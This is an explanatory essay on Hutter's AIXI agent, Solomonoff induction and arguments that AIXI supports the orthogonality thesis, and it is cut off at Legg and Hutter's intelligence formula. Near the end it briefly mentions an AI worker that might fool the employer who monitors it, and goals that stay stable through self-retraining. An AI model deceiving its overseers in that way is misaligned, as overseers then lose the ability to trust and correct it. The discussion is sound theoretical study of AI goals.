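# AIXI's separation of prediction from reward, and what it shows about intelligence and goals

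## The orthogonality thesis and the idea of an ideal agent

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would learn to do well in any environment a computer could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed it in the early 2000s by combining a general method of prediction with the pursuit of reward. No machine can run it, and Hutter proposed it as a theory of perfect intelligence.

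In the philosophy of artificial intelligence, the orthogonality thesis is roughly the claim that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including one that people would find pointless or monstrous. Writers on the risks of AI often cite AIXI as a formal picture of the thesis, because its definition has separate terms for prediction and reward, and the reward can be anything.

### The thesis in its weak and strong forms

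The standard wording of the thesis comes from *The Superintelligent Will*, where the philosopher Bostrom (2012) wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a step towards something else. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. Bostrom chose deliberately odd examples, such as an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He thought goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human ones.

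Bostrom's argument depends heavily on his definition of intelligence as something like instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not the ends are worth having. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still be a superb planner and so count as highly intelligent. He treats moral knowledge the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, an agent might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

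A critic could fairly object that Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence makes the thesis weaker than it sounds, because it leaves out much of what people ordinarily call wisdom. Bostrom chose the definition for a practical reason, which is that a system that plans well can have a great effect on the world whether or not a philosopher would call it rational.

The words "more or less" allow for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to connect with an agent's decisions to count as the agent's goal, and that connection may take some intelligence. A mind that can rewrite itself and badly wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be very hard in practice.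 *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws the lesson that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal, including human welfare.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that, for any goal an agent could tractably pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or specially complicated, and that its goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

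He explains the strong form with a story about aliens who offer a fortune for every paperclip. People could easily work out how to respond. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high number, while still meeting needs such as eating. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has the same questions to answer, so it should be able to answer them at least as well. The thesis does not cover goals that nobody could achieve for any payment, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

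Yudkowsky also describes a case in which the strong form would be false but the weak form could still be true. In this case, an agent can keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stops it from noticing how pointless they are, and the same defect makes it a worse planner than a human paid to make them. One example of a possible agent is enough to support the weak form for that agent's goal. Supporting the strong form is much harder, because it requires comparing how different goals affect an agent's ability.

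### Hume on belief and desire

The idea behind the thesis is much older than computers. Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We use reason to find out what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and if he wanted nothing, the arithmetic would not move him to act. Hume therefore called reason "the slave of the passions". He also argued that reason cannot overrule a passion, since a passion does not represent anything and so cannot be false. Reason can only correct the beliefs that come with a passion, as when a man stops longing for a fruit because he learns that it tastes bad. On this view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched has made no mistake in reasoning.

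Philosophers now call the general position the Humean theory of motivation. On this theory, belief produces action only together with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes it as probably still the dominant view, and describes an argument from "direction of fit" as perhaps its most sophisticated defence. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so contrary evidence counts against it, whereas a desire is for the world to change, so a person has no reason to give it up just because it is not yet satisfied. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Thomas Scanlon, among others, reject the theory and hold that a moral belief can itself move a person. One reply on their side is that a single state of mind could have both directions of fit, provided they concern different things. A virtuous person, for example, could be in a single state that is both a belief that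 something ought to come about and a desire for it to come about.

Hume's view, if correct, answers one objection to the orthogonality thesis, which is that enough intelligence would give an agent true beliefs about what is good, and that these would give it good motives. But Bostrom says the thesis does not depend on Hume. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs prompt it to do. High intelligence might not produce the motivating beliefs at all. Or it might be possible to build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires, but can still be directed toward any goal.

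That last possibility matters for AIXI because it distinguishes two easily confused claims. The *independence of goals* is the claim that agents of high ability can exist with widely different goals. The *separability of parts* is the claim that an agent has one part that holds predictions and another that holds goals, and that a designer could replace either without changing the other. Bostrom's alien system would be evidence for independence even if nobody could find a boundary between its knowledge and its aims. It is safer to infer independence from separability than the reverse. If a designer can swap an agent's goals without changing its ability, then equally able agents with different goals are possible. This is a large part of AIXI's appeal to defenders of the thesis.

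### The loop of agent and environment

AIXI belongs to a theory in which an agent and its environment take turns. For example, the agent could be a commuter who drives to work each morning by a bridge or a tunnel. Her *action* is the choice of route. The *environment* is whatever responds to the action, in this case the roads, the weather and the other drivers. It returns an *observation*, such as a queue at the toll booth, and a *reward*, which is a number. If she cares only about time, the reward can be minus the length of the trip in minutes, so a 25-minute drive gives a reward of −25.

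*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the setup compactly. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t = (o_t, r_t)$, which consists of an observation and a reward. The *history* is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history. A simple example is "take the bridge unless it was jammed last time". The agent must find a policy that earns a high total reward without knowing in advance which environment it is in.

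The theory puts no limit on how complicated the environment may be, and today's traffic may depend on yesterday's or last year's. But it makes one large simplification by treating the agent as separate from its environment, whereas any real agent is part of the world it acts on. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, calls the model "dualistic" for this reason. The commuter's car is part of the traffic, and a crash on the bridge could injure the person making the choices, but the loop represents neither fact.

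### Updating, expected value and simplicity

The commuter does not know whether there are roadworks near the bridge this month. Say she gives that a probability of 0.25, and thinks roadworks would delay her on 80% of days, against 20% in a normal month. Then she meets a delay. Bayes's theorem gives the new probability of a hypothesis $H$ after an observation $x$:

$$P(H \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(x \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

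She multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to what she saw, then rescales the results so they add up to one. For roadworks, this gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 before rescaling, and for a normal month, 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, so the probability of roadworks rises to 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57. A second delay would raise it to about 0.84. This method is called Bayesian updating, and the starting probabilities are called the *prior*. A hypothesis that starts at exactly zero stays there whatever she sees.

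She can predict without deciding which hypothesis is true. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) makes the general point that one can predict by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its current probability. After one delay, her averaged probability of a delay on the bridge rises from 0.35 to about 0.54.

To act, she needs *expected value*, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the bridge takes 25 minutes when clear and 45 when not, and the tunnel always takes 34. Before the delay, the bridge's expected time was 32 minutes, so she was right to take it. Now it is nearly 36, so she should switch to the tunnel.

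Her two hypotheses came from common sense. An ideal agent would need a complete list of hypotheses and a way to set the prior before it knew anything. The theory gets both from computer programs. A *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a very simple imaginary computer in which a head moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols by a fixed table of rules. Nearly all computer scientists believe that for any fixed procedure a person could carry out, there is a Turing machine that can carry it out too. A *universal Turing machine* can imitate any other Turing machine given a description of it, much as one laptop can run any program. So a hypothesis about an environment can be a program that works out which percepts would follow which actions, and a single universal machine can run all such programs.

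Programs also provide a measure of simplicity. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a random number of a thousand digits with a row of one thousand 9s. Both are equally long to write out, but a one-line program prints the 9s, while a program for the random number has to contain more or less all of its digits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program $p$ that makes a universal machine $U$ print it:

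$$K(x) = \min_p \{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

The measure depends on the choice of universal machine $U$. Any string, however complicated, has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine, because a designer can build the string into the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as contrived and assume a "natural" one without extreme biases, but they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

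In 1964 Ray Solomonoff combined these ideas into a method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The method doesn't include a goal, so AIXI adds one, which is to maximize expected future reward. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines AIXI in a one-line formula with one sum over future rewards and another over programs. The agent picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

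Under this arrangement, the commuter's goal can change without changing her forecast. If she stops caring about minutes and starts caring about the view of the river, she should go back to the bridge, but her probability of a delay there is still 0.54. The example could hardly have come out otherwise, though, because it kept probabilities and minutes separate from the start.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes much the same complaint about decision theory as a whole. He argues that it assumes an agent's knowledge is independent of its values, which is mathematically convenient but unrealistic for living things, whose knowledge and values evolved together. Rathmanner and Hutter, by contrast, suggest that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal inference combined with optimal decision-making. AIXI's two terms would then correspond to something in the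 nature of intelligence, but if Heylighen is right, they may reflect only how Hutter chose to write the formula.

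## How AIXI joins a predictor to a reward sum

Solomonoff's method is for an observer that never acts. The observer receives symbols one at a time, such as zeros and ones, and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Hutter built AIXI by letting the observer act and giving it a number to maximize.

### Solomonoff's prior and its error bound

Imagine that coin flips supply the program for a universal Turing machine $U$, one bit per flip. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$. Any particular program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so

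$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, and a 10-bit program therefore counts for 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The shortest program for $x$ contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ by itself, so $M(x)$ is never smaller than that.

The probability of the next symbol is the probability of the string including that symbol divided by the probability of the string so far, or $M(x_{1:t})/M(x_{<t})$. In effect, this discards every program whose output contradicts the string so far, then compares the remaining weight of programs that output a zero next with that of programs that output a one. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) also writes the prior as a weighted average of probability distributions, with weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ for each distribution $\nu$ in a class that includes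 every computable one. This is the same kind of average as the commuter's forecast, but over infinitely many hypotheses instead of two.

How good are the forecasts? Suppose the shortest program for the whole sequence is 100 bits long. At each step $M$ gives the true next symbol some probability, and the product of all these probabilities is $M$'s probability for the entire sequence, which cannot fall below $2^{-100}$. Every time the true symbol gets a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves. This can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence goes on. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, derives a related bound on the squared shortfalls:

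$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln 2\cdot K(x_{1:\infty})$$

The right-hand side is about 35 for the 100-bit sequence. An infinite sum can stay under 35 only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the probability the predictor gives to the right symbol must approach 1.

Most real sequences are partly random, and then nobody can be certain of the next symbol. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that his forecasts still converge to the true probabilities $\mu$, provided some program can compute them. The total expected squared error is again at most about $\frac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$. Hutter extended this from forecasts to decisions. Let $L_n^{\mu}$ be the expected loss over $n$ steps of someone who knows the true probabilities, and $L_n^{M}$ the loss of someone who uses Solomonoff's. Then

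$$0 \;\le\; L_n^{M}-L_n^{\mu} \;\le\; 2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)+2\sqrt{L_n^{\mu}\,\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}$$

Suppose the loss is the number of wrong guesses and $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits. By the time the informed guesser has made 10,000 mistakes, the other guesser has made at most about 1,800 more, or 18%. By the time the informed guesser has made a million, the excess is at most about 17,000, which is under 2%.

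The loss can be any bounded function. One forecaster may hate false alarms and another missed storms, but both can use the same $M$ because they use the loss function only to decide what to announce. The separation between prediction and goal is about as clean as it could be, which is easy to achieve here because a forecaster's choices don't affect the weather, so two forecasters with opposite tastes still receive the same data.

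### Programs that respond to actions

An agent's choices do affect what it receives. To allow for this, Hutter replaces programs that print a fixed sequence with programs that read actions and print percepts. He pictures the agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each also has a private tape that the other cannot read. The environment has to print each percept before it reads the next action, so a percept can depend on past actions but not on future ones. The prior becomes

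$$\xi(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $q$ is a program for an environment, $a_{1:m}$ is a list of actions and $e_{1:m}$ is the list of percepts that follow. This is a probability for percepts on the supposition that the agent takes certain actions. It contains no forecast of the actions themselves.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has a compact modern version of the same idea. It takes a countable class of environments $\nu$, gives each a prior weight $w(\nu)$ greater than zero, and averages them into a single "mixture environment":

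$$\xi^{\pi}(\cdot)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu^{\pi}(\cdot)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy. AIXI is then the optimal policy for the mixture. As the history grows, the weights change by Bayes's theorem, as the commuter's did. If each environment is a deterministic program, the update is very simple. A program either printed exactly the percepts that arrived or it did not, so the agent strikes out the ones that did not and rescales the rest. The actions enter only as conditions. An agent learns nothing about the world from the fact that it went left, only from what happened next.

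Solomonoff's convergence result carries over to AIXI. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof because they don't affect the argument. But the guarantee covers only forecasts about the actions the agent takes. Its forecasts about other actions may stay wrong indefinitely, and it needs those forecasts to compare its options when choosing an action.

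There is also no general bound on lost reward like the one on prediction errors. Hutter's simplest illustration has two possible worlds. In one, a first action of 0 leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and a first action of 1 leads to no reward at any later step. In the other, the consequences are reversed. An agent that does not know which world it is in risks all future reward on its first move, and if it chooses wrongly, predicting perfectly afterwards cannot recover the loss. Good prediction therefore does not guarantee a good outcome, even for an ideal agent.

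### The formula

In the report's notation, with $t$ for the present step and $m$ for the last one, AIXI chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_t+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. A complete future is a particular list of actions and percepts up to step $m$. For each future, the last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would have produced the actual past and would go on to produce that future. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. Multiplying the two gives the future's contribution to the expected reward, up to a constant factor that is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice.

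The rest of the formula works backwards from the last step. It sums over the possible percepts at each of the environment's moves and takes the action with the highest total at each of the agent's moves. The order matters because a later action can depend on percepts that arrive before it. Chess programs search in a similar way, but they assume the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, whereas AIXI averages over replies.

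| Part of the formula | Role |
|---|---|
| $\sum 2^{-\ell(q)}$ | Belief: how probable each future is, given the past |
| $[r_t+\cdots+r_m]$ | Goal: how much each future is worth |
| Alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ | Planning: finding the best action from the other two |
| The last step $m$, and any discount on later rewards | Neither belief nor goal |

Hutter assigns the first three roles similarly. He describes $\xi$ as a universal belief about the environment, the total expected reward as the utility function, and the alternation as abstract planning.

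Hutter also calls the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up reward, the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. The choice of universal machine matters too, because it determines which programs are short. A horizon of one step is too short for chess, where the reward comes at the end of the game. An infinite horizon can be worse. Hutter imagines a job in which $s$ consecutive days of work earn $s^2$ days of holiday, and only the holidays bring any reward. An agent with 90 days in total should work for 9 and rest for 81, since alternating two days of work with four of rest would give it only 60 days off. But with an infinite horizon, another day of work always earns a longer holiday, so the agent works forever and gets no reward.

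The usual way to keep the sum finite is to discount later rewards. If the agent has a probability $\gamma$ of surviving each step, it makes sense to multiply a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, rewards several hundred steps away hardly count. The designer still has to pick a time scale, in this case about 100 steps. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age, and remarks that people seldom plan for more years ahead than about the number they have already lived.

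It seems fairest to count the horizon as a separate choice. Patience is arguably part of a goal, since two people may like the same things but differ over how long they would wait for them, but the horizon also affects how far the agent has to trust its forecasts. Hutter points out that the proofs make $\xi$ a good approximation to the truth only when the history is much longer than the stretch ahead, and an agent with a very distant horizon never meets that condition.

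### Going left for red and right for blue

In a small example, an agent can go left or right, after which a light shows red or blue. The agent considers only two programs. Program A is 3 bits long and shows red on the left and blue on the right. Program B is 5 bits long and does the reverse. Their weights are $2^{-3}=1/8$ and $2^{-5}=1/32$, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2.

If red gives a reward of 1 and blue gives 0, going left has an expected reward of 0.8 and going right 0.2, so the agent should go left. If the rewards are swapped, going left has an expected reward of 0.2 and going right 0.8, so it should go right. The probability of seeing red on the left is 0.8 in both cases.

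With two moves, the alternation in the formula starts to matter. If a red light gives a reward of 1, a fixed plan of going left twice has an expected total of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. But a blue light on the first move would rule out program A, and the agent could then go right for a guaranteed reward of 1. This flexible plan has an expected total of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. AIXI's formula includes such plans because the second maximization comes after the agent sees the first result.

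As with the commuter, the forecast stays the same when the goal changes. However, in the example we were told which colour earns a reward, and AIXI isn't given that information.

### The agent has to predict its reward

Since AIXI's percepts include rewards, a program that serves as a hypothesis has to print rewards as well as colours. Suppose that one extra bit specifies which colour pays. The two programs become four:

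| Program | Length | Starting weight | Result of going left | Result of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, red pays | 4 bits | 0.4 | red, reward 1 | blue, reward 0 |
| A, blue pays | 4 bits | 0.4 | red, reward 0 | blue, reward 1 |
| B, red pays | 6 bits | 0.1 | blue, reward 0 | red, reward 1 |
| B, blue pays | 6 bits | 0.1 | blue, reward 1 | red, reward 0 |

The probability of red on the left is still 0.8. But the expected reward is now 0.5 in either direction, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Suppose it goes left and sees red. If a reward of 1 came with the light, only the first program remains, and the agent should keep going left. If the reward was 0, only the second remains, and the agent should go right from then on.

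If a designer switches the reward from red to blue, she changes the environment but leaves the agent's prior and formula the same. The agent then receives different percepts, and a different program remains consistent with them. AIXI now has a new belief about which histories produce reward, which looks from the outside like a new goal.

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the first statement of AIXI, Hutter set out to solve "the problem of unknown goal and environment" with one theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the workings of the environment and the reward function as two unknowns for AIXI, and covers both with a single prior.

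AIXI is built to maximize the sum of one part of its input, the reward, and has to learn everything else. Before Hutter singles out the reward, the agent and the environment are symmetrical, each a machine that reads the other's output. He singles it out because, he writes, people will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what is good, not the other way round. In a narrow sense, then, every AIXI agent has the same goal, but environments differ in how they give out reward.

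Rewards can also carry ordinary information about the world. Hutter shows this by giving AIXI Solomonoff's task of predicting the next bit of a sequence. The agent's action is its guess, and the reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent needs no other observation, because if it guesses 0 and gets no reward, it knows the bit was 1. Here the reward signal is the agent's only evidence, and it would be hard to separate the part that concerns the goal from the part that concerns the facts.

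The change also weakens what Hutter could prove. For an agent that looks one step ahead, his bound on the number of wrong guesses is proportional to $2^{K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence, while the watcher's bound was proportional to $K$. For a sequence with a complexity of 100 bits, the bound rises from about 100 mistakes to about $10^{30}$. Each mistake by the watcher removes half the remaining weight, whereas the proof for AIXI shows only that each mistake removes at least one program. Hutter suspected that the true number of mistakes was far lower. He could not construct a sequence on which AIXI did much worse than the watcher, but he also could not prove that none exists.

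AIXI can also learn from observations that carry no reward, as Hutter's discussion of learning from examples shows. A teacher shows the agent many objects with their names, then shows an object with a question mark and rewards the right name. The short programs that fit the examples have to contain the rule that connects objects with names, because that rule makes the data compressible. So the agent learns the rule from observations alone. It needs rewards only to learn that a question mark calls for the missing name, which takes a small, fixed amount of information. Without the examples, it would have to learn the whole rule from rewards, which would usually take far longer.

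Hutter argues this informally rather than proving it, but the argument is plausible. It suggests that a change in the reward can leave most of an agent's knowledge usable. If the teacher began to reward wrong names, the agent would still need to know the right ones to avoid them. It would have to replace only the small part of its knowledge about what the teacher rewards.

### An agent that knows its reward function

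A different design would fit the simple picture better. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that AIXI directly models only agents that maximize an external reward signal. They generalize it so that a utility function scores the whole history, and the environment doesn't need to send rewards. In the formula, a function $u$ of the actions and observations replaces the bracketed sum of rewards, and the programs $q$ only have to print observations.

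In the red and blue example, an agent whose utility function favours red goes left at once, for an expected utility of 0.8, because it has nothing to learn about payoffs. If the designer replaces the function with one that favours blue, the agent goes right at once. This time she has changed the agent, not the environment, and the sum over programs stays the same.

| | AIXI | Agent with an explicit utility function |
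|---|---|---|
| What the programs predict | Observations and rewards | Observations |
| Where the designer changes the goal | In the environment | In the agent |
| Is the agent uncertain about what pays? | Yes, until it has evidence | No |
| Effect of the change on forecasts | Different rewards lead to different updates | None while the history is the same |

The last entry in the table holds as long as the two agents have the same history, because agents with the same prior then make the same forecasts even if their utility functions differ. Their histories may soon differ, since one goes left and the other right, and each learns about the places it visits. In this tiny example, one look in either direction resolves all the uncertainty, but in a larger world the agents could end up knowing very different things.

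AIXI seems to illustrate two claims, the separability of parts and the independence of goals. Separability is close to literally true of the agent with an explicit utility function, but it holds only in a looser sense for AIXI as Hutter defined it. The belief term and the reward term are separate factors in AIXI's formula, but the designer cannot specify what earns reward by changing the reward term, and the belief term has to help represent the goal. The independence of goals does not depend on this difference between the two agents.

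### Computability and AIXItl

No computer can run AIXI, because its formula sums over every program that fits the history, and no algorithm can work out in general what all those programs will eventually print. Hutter thought AIXI was at least limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm could produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settled on the right action, though nobody would know when it had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI in its default form is not limit-computable. It also gives a limit-computable version that comes within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward.

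Hutter's own response to the problem was AIXItl, a bounded variant that limits programs to length $l$ and computing time $t$ per step. These programs are candidate policies, whereas AIXI's programs are models of the environment. Each policy reads the history and outputs an action and a rating, its estimate of the reward it will collect from then on.

A program could rate itself too highly, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length. It keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that their ratings never exceed their expected reward under $\xi$, the universal mixture that AIXI uses. At every step it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action from the one with the highest rating. A program that runs out of time gets a rating of zero for that step.

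Hutter proves that AIXItl always has at least as high a rating as any program within the limits that passes the check. Each step takes time of order $2^l \cdot t$, where $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$ for programs of up to 100 bits, and the initial search through proofs usually takes even longer. The guarantee also has two gaps. AIXItl never uses a program without a short proof that its ratings are never too high, even if the program acts very well. And because the best-rated program can change from one step to the next, a program may have to continue a plan that another one started.

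AIXItl also loses AIXI's apparent separation of beliefs and goals. The program that chooses the action could pass the check by going straight from the history to an action and a rating, without one part that predicts percepts and another that adds up rewards. The belief term and the reward term still define the standard that the ratings have to meet.

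## The argument from AIXI to the orthogonality thesis

AIXI's formula adds up rewards but doesn't specify what they are given for. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong uses this feature to argue for the orthogonality thesis. He points out that one can pair any measurable goal with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it. In theory, he says, AIXI is the best of all reward-maximizing agents, and it works for any reward signal. So in this extreme case the thesis "seems true". His 2012 draft of the paper went further, saying that AIXI worked for any utility function and that the thesis seemed "trivially true". A reader objected that AIXI maximizes only a signal from its senses, and the published version has the more careful wording.

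Yudkowsky similarly argues that theorists can write down formulas for agents with unlimited computing power that optimize any given goal. The orthogonality thesis clearly holds for such agents, so they are counterexamples to the claim that all possible minds must want a certain thing.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A reward signal can represent any measurable goal.
2. For any reward signal, AIXI's formula defines an agent that maximizes it.
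3. No agent is better than AIXI at obtaining reward, so AIXI is as intelligent as an agent can be.
4. Therefore, for any measurable goal, there is a maximally intelligent ideal agent with that goal.
5. If an ideal agent can have a goal, so can some highly intelligent agent that could exist in our world.
6. Therefore, highly intelligent agents that could exist in our world can have more or less any final goal.

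Premise 3 needs a small correction, because AIXI is the best agent only on average. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe a game in which a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes. By the 13th round an intelligent player has learned to say yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots a player who says yes. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter nevertheless consider yes the more intelligent choice, given what the player knew. Step 4 still follows if we limit premise 3 to the claim that no agent does better than AIXI on average.

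### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong says that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. Bostrom's example is a mind that wants to be stupid, though Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such a mind became intelligent. A more technical example uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. An agent could want to prove the statement that a more intelligent version of itself could not prove, so becoming that version would prevent it from achieving its goal.

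He also excludes goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or one that the agent needs twenty years to check each time. But he allows impossible goals. He says an intelligent agent could aim to disprove a basic rule of logic, and would soon realize that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. AIXI's formula would not help an agent choose a policy for such a goal, because every policy would earn the same reward of zero.

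Armstrong's restricted thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", apart from these exclusions. It is about which agents are possible, and he doesn't try to show that a given agent could move freely from one goal to another. He only needs to argue for high-intelligence agents, because one can always make an agent less intelligent.

### From ideal agents to physical ones

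No computer can run AIXI, so the argument depends heavily on premise 5. Armstrong supports it with a thought experiment in which an AIXI-like super-agent with unlimited resources and some goal G must design an agent that could exist in our world and would accomplish G there. Because the super-agent is vastly intelligent, it would design the physical agent that is most effective at G. Armstrong says it doesn't matter that the designer is impossible, because if it could succeed, the agent it designs is possible.

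That last conditional is correct, but it leaves open whether the designer would succeed. A perfect engineer could find the best engine that the laws of physics allow but could not build a perpetual motion machine. Likewise, the super-agent would find the physical agent that does best at G, but that agent might be rather stupid. The thought experiment therefore gives no reason to reject the view that any physical mind clever enough to run a large company also comes to care about people. Someone who holds that view would expect a super-agent that wanted only paperclips to search every possible design and end up with a dim agent.

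Armstrong's stronger point is that anyone who denies the thesis for a goal G must accept seven claims. The first is that no efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G. It would follow that a human society could not design such an algorithm even with a million years and huge resources, that no pattern of reinforcement learning could train one, and that no evolutionary pressure could produce one. He admits that the later claims follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so the seven are not separate pieces of evidence.

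One of Armstrong's arguments does appeal to experience. He counts a human society as an algorithm, so if no effective agent could have goal G, even a highly motivated society could not achieve G. He thinks this runs counter to everything we know about human nature. People do pursue all sorts of goals for pay or under threat, which supports his point. But people who work for pay want the pay, and their final goals are still ordinary human ones.

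Armstrong deals with this by putting the employer and the worker into one machine. The employer measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the worker if there is none. The worker is a capable agent that wants above all to survive. Armstrong says that a system has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and by that standard the machine as a whole has goal G. A critic could object that neither part need care about G for its own sake. Armstrong's standard still seems good enough for predicting what the machine will do, at least until the worker becomes clever enough to fool the employer.

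Yudkowsky uses a different argument to get from ideal agents to physical ones. He knows of no reason why agents that maximize worthwhile happiness should have practical versions while paperclip maximizers do not. Someone who thinks all AIs will come to value sapient life has to claim that researchers can make the ideal formulas efficient for that goal but not for paperclips. This is a fair challenge, but the formulas are far from practical. The latest ones he describes, from early 2017, need computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements the agent considers. For a size of 10, that could mean $2^{2^{10}}$ steps, a number with 309 digits.

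He also reports a doubt from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano gives some weight to the possibility that only certain goals would remain stable in a powerful physical agent that can examine and retrain itself. Such an agent might be able to supervise its own retraining properly only if its goals are direct functions of its sense data. The goals that would not remain stable might then include the ones that are good for people.

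Heylighen objects more generally that an intelligence kept separate from values would be overwhelmed by the number of possible futures it had to search, a difficulty known as the frame problem. An ideal agent could evaluate them all, but no physical computer can. Language models avoid the problem, in his view, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge and so can focus on what is relevant. If he is right, a physical agent cannot be a small AIXI with an interchangeable goal. But the super-agent could instead give its paperclip maker shortcuts for reasoning about wire, factories and markets that would be useless for most other goals. Heylighen's objection therefore counts more against agents with separable parts than against capable agents with strange goals.

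A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested another way the thesis could fail. An agent might need philosophical ability, meaning skill at working on confusing problems that nobody can state formally, to improve itself beyond a certain level, and that same ability might reliably lead it to one particular goal. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that this was very unlikely, not that it was impossible. The commenter still thought it more likely than that. The example of AIXI doesn't settle the disagreement, because AIXI's ability comes from unlimited computation, so it doesn't need skills that a physical agent might need.

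In the published paper, Armstrong says that his results make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but do not "prove" it. For those agents he defends a weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains final goals extremely little. He thinks this claim has nearly all the same practical implications as the thesis.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence and the charge of circularity

Premise 3 also moves from "best at obtaining reward" to "most intelligent". The usual justification is a formal measure of intelligence from Legg and Hutter. They reviewed informal definitions by psychologists and other experts and summed them up as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for this is

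$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

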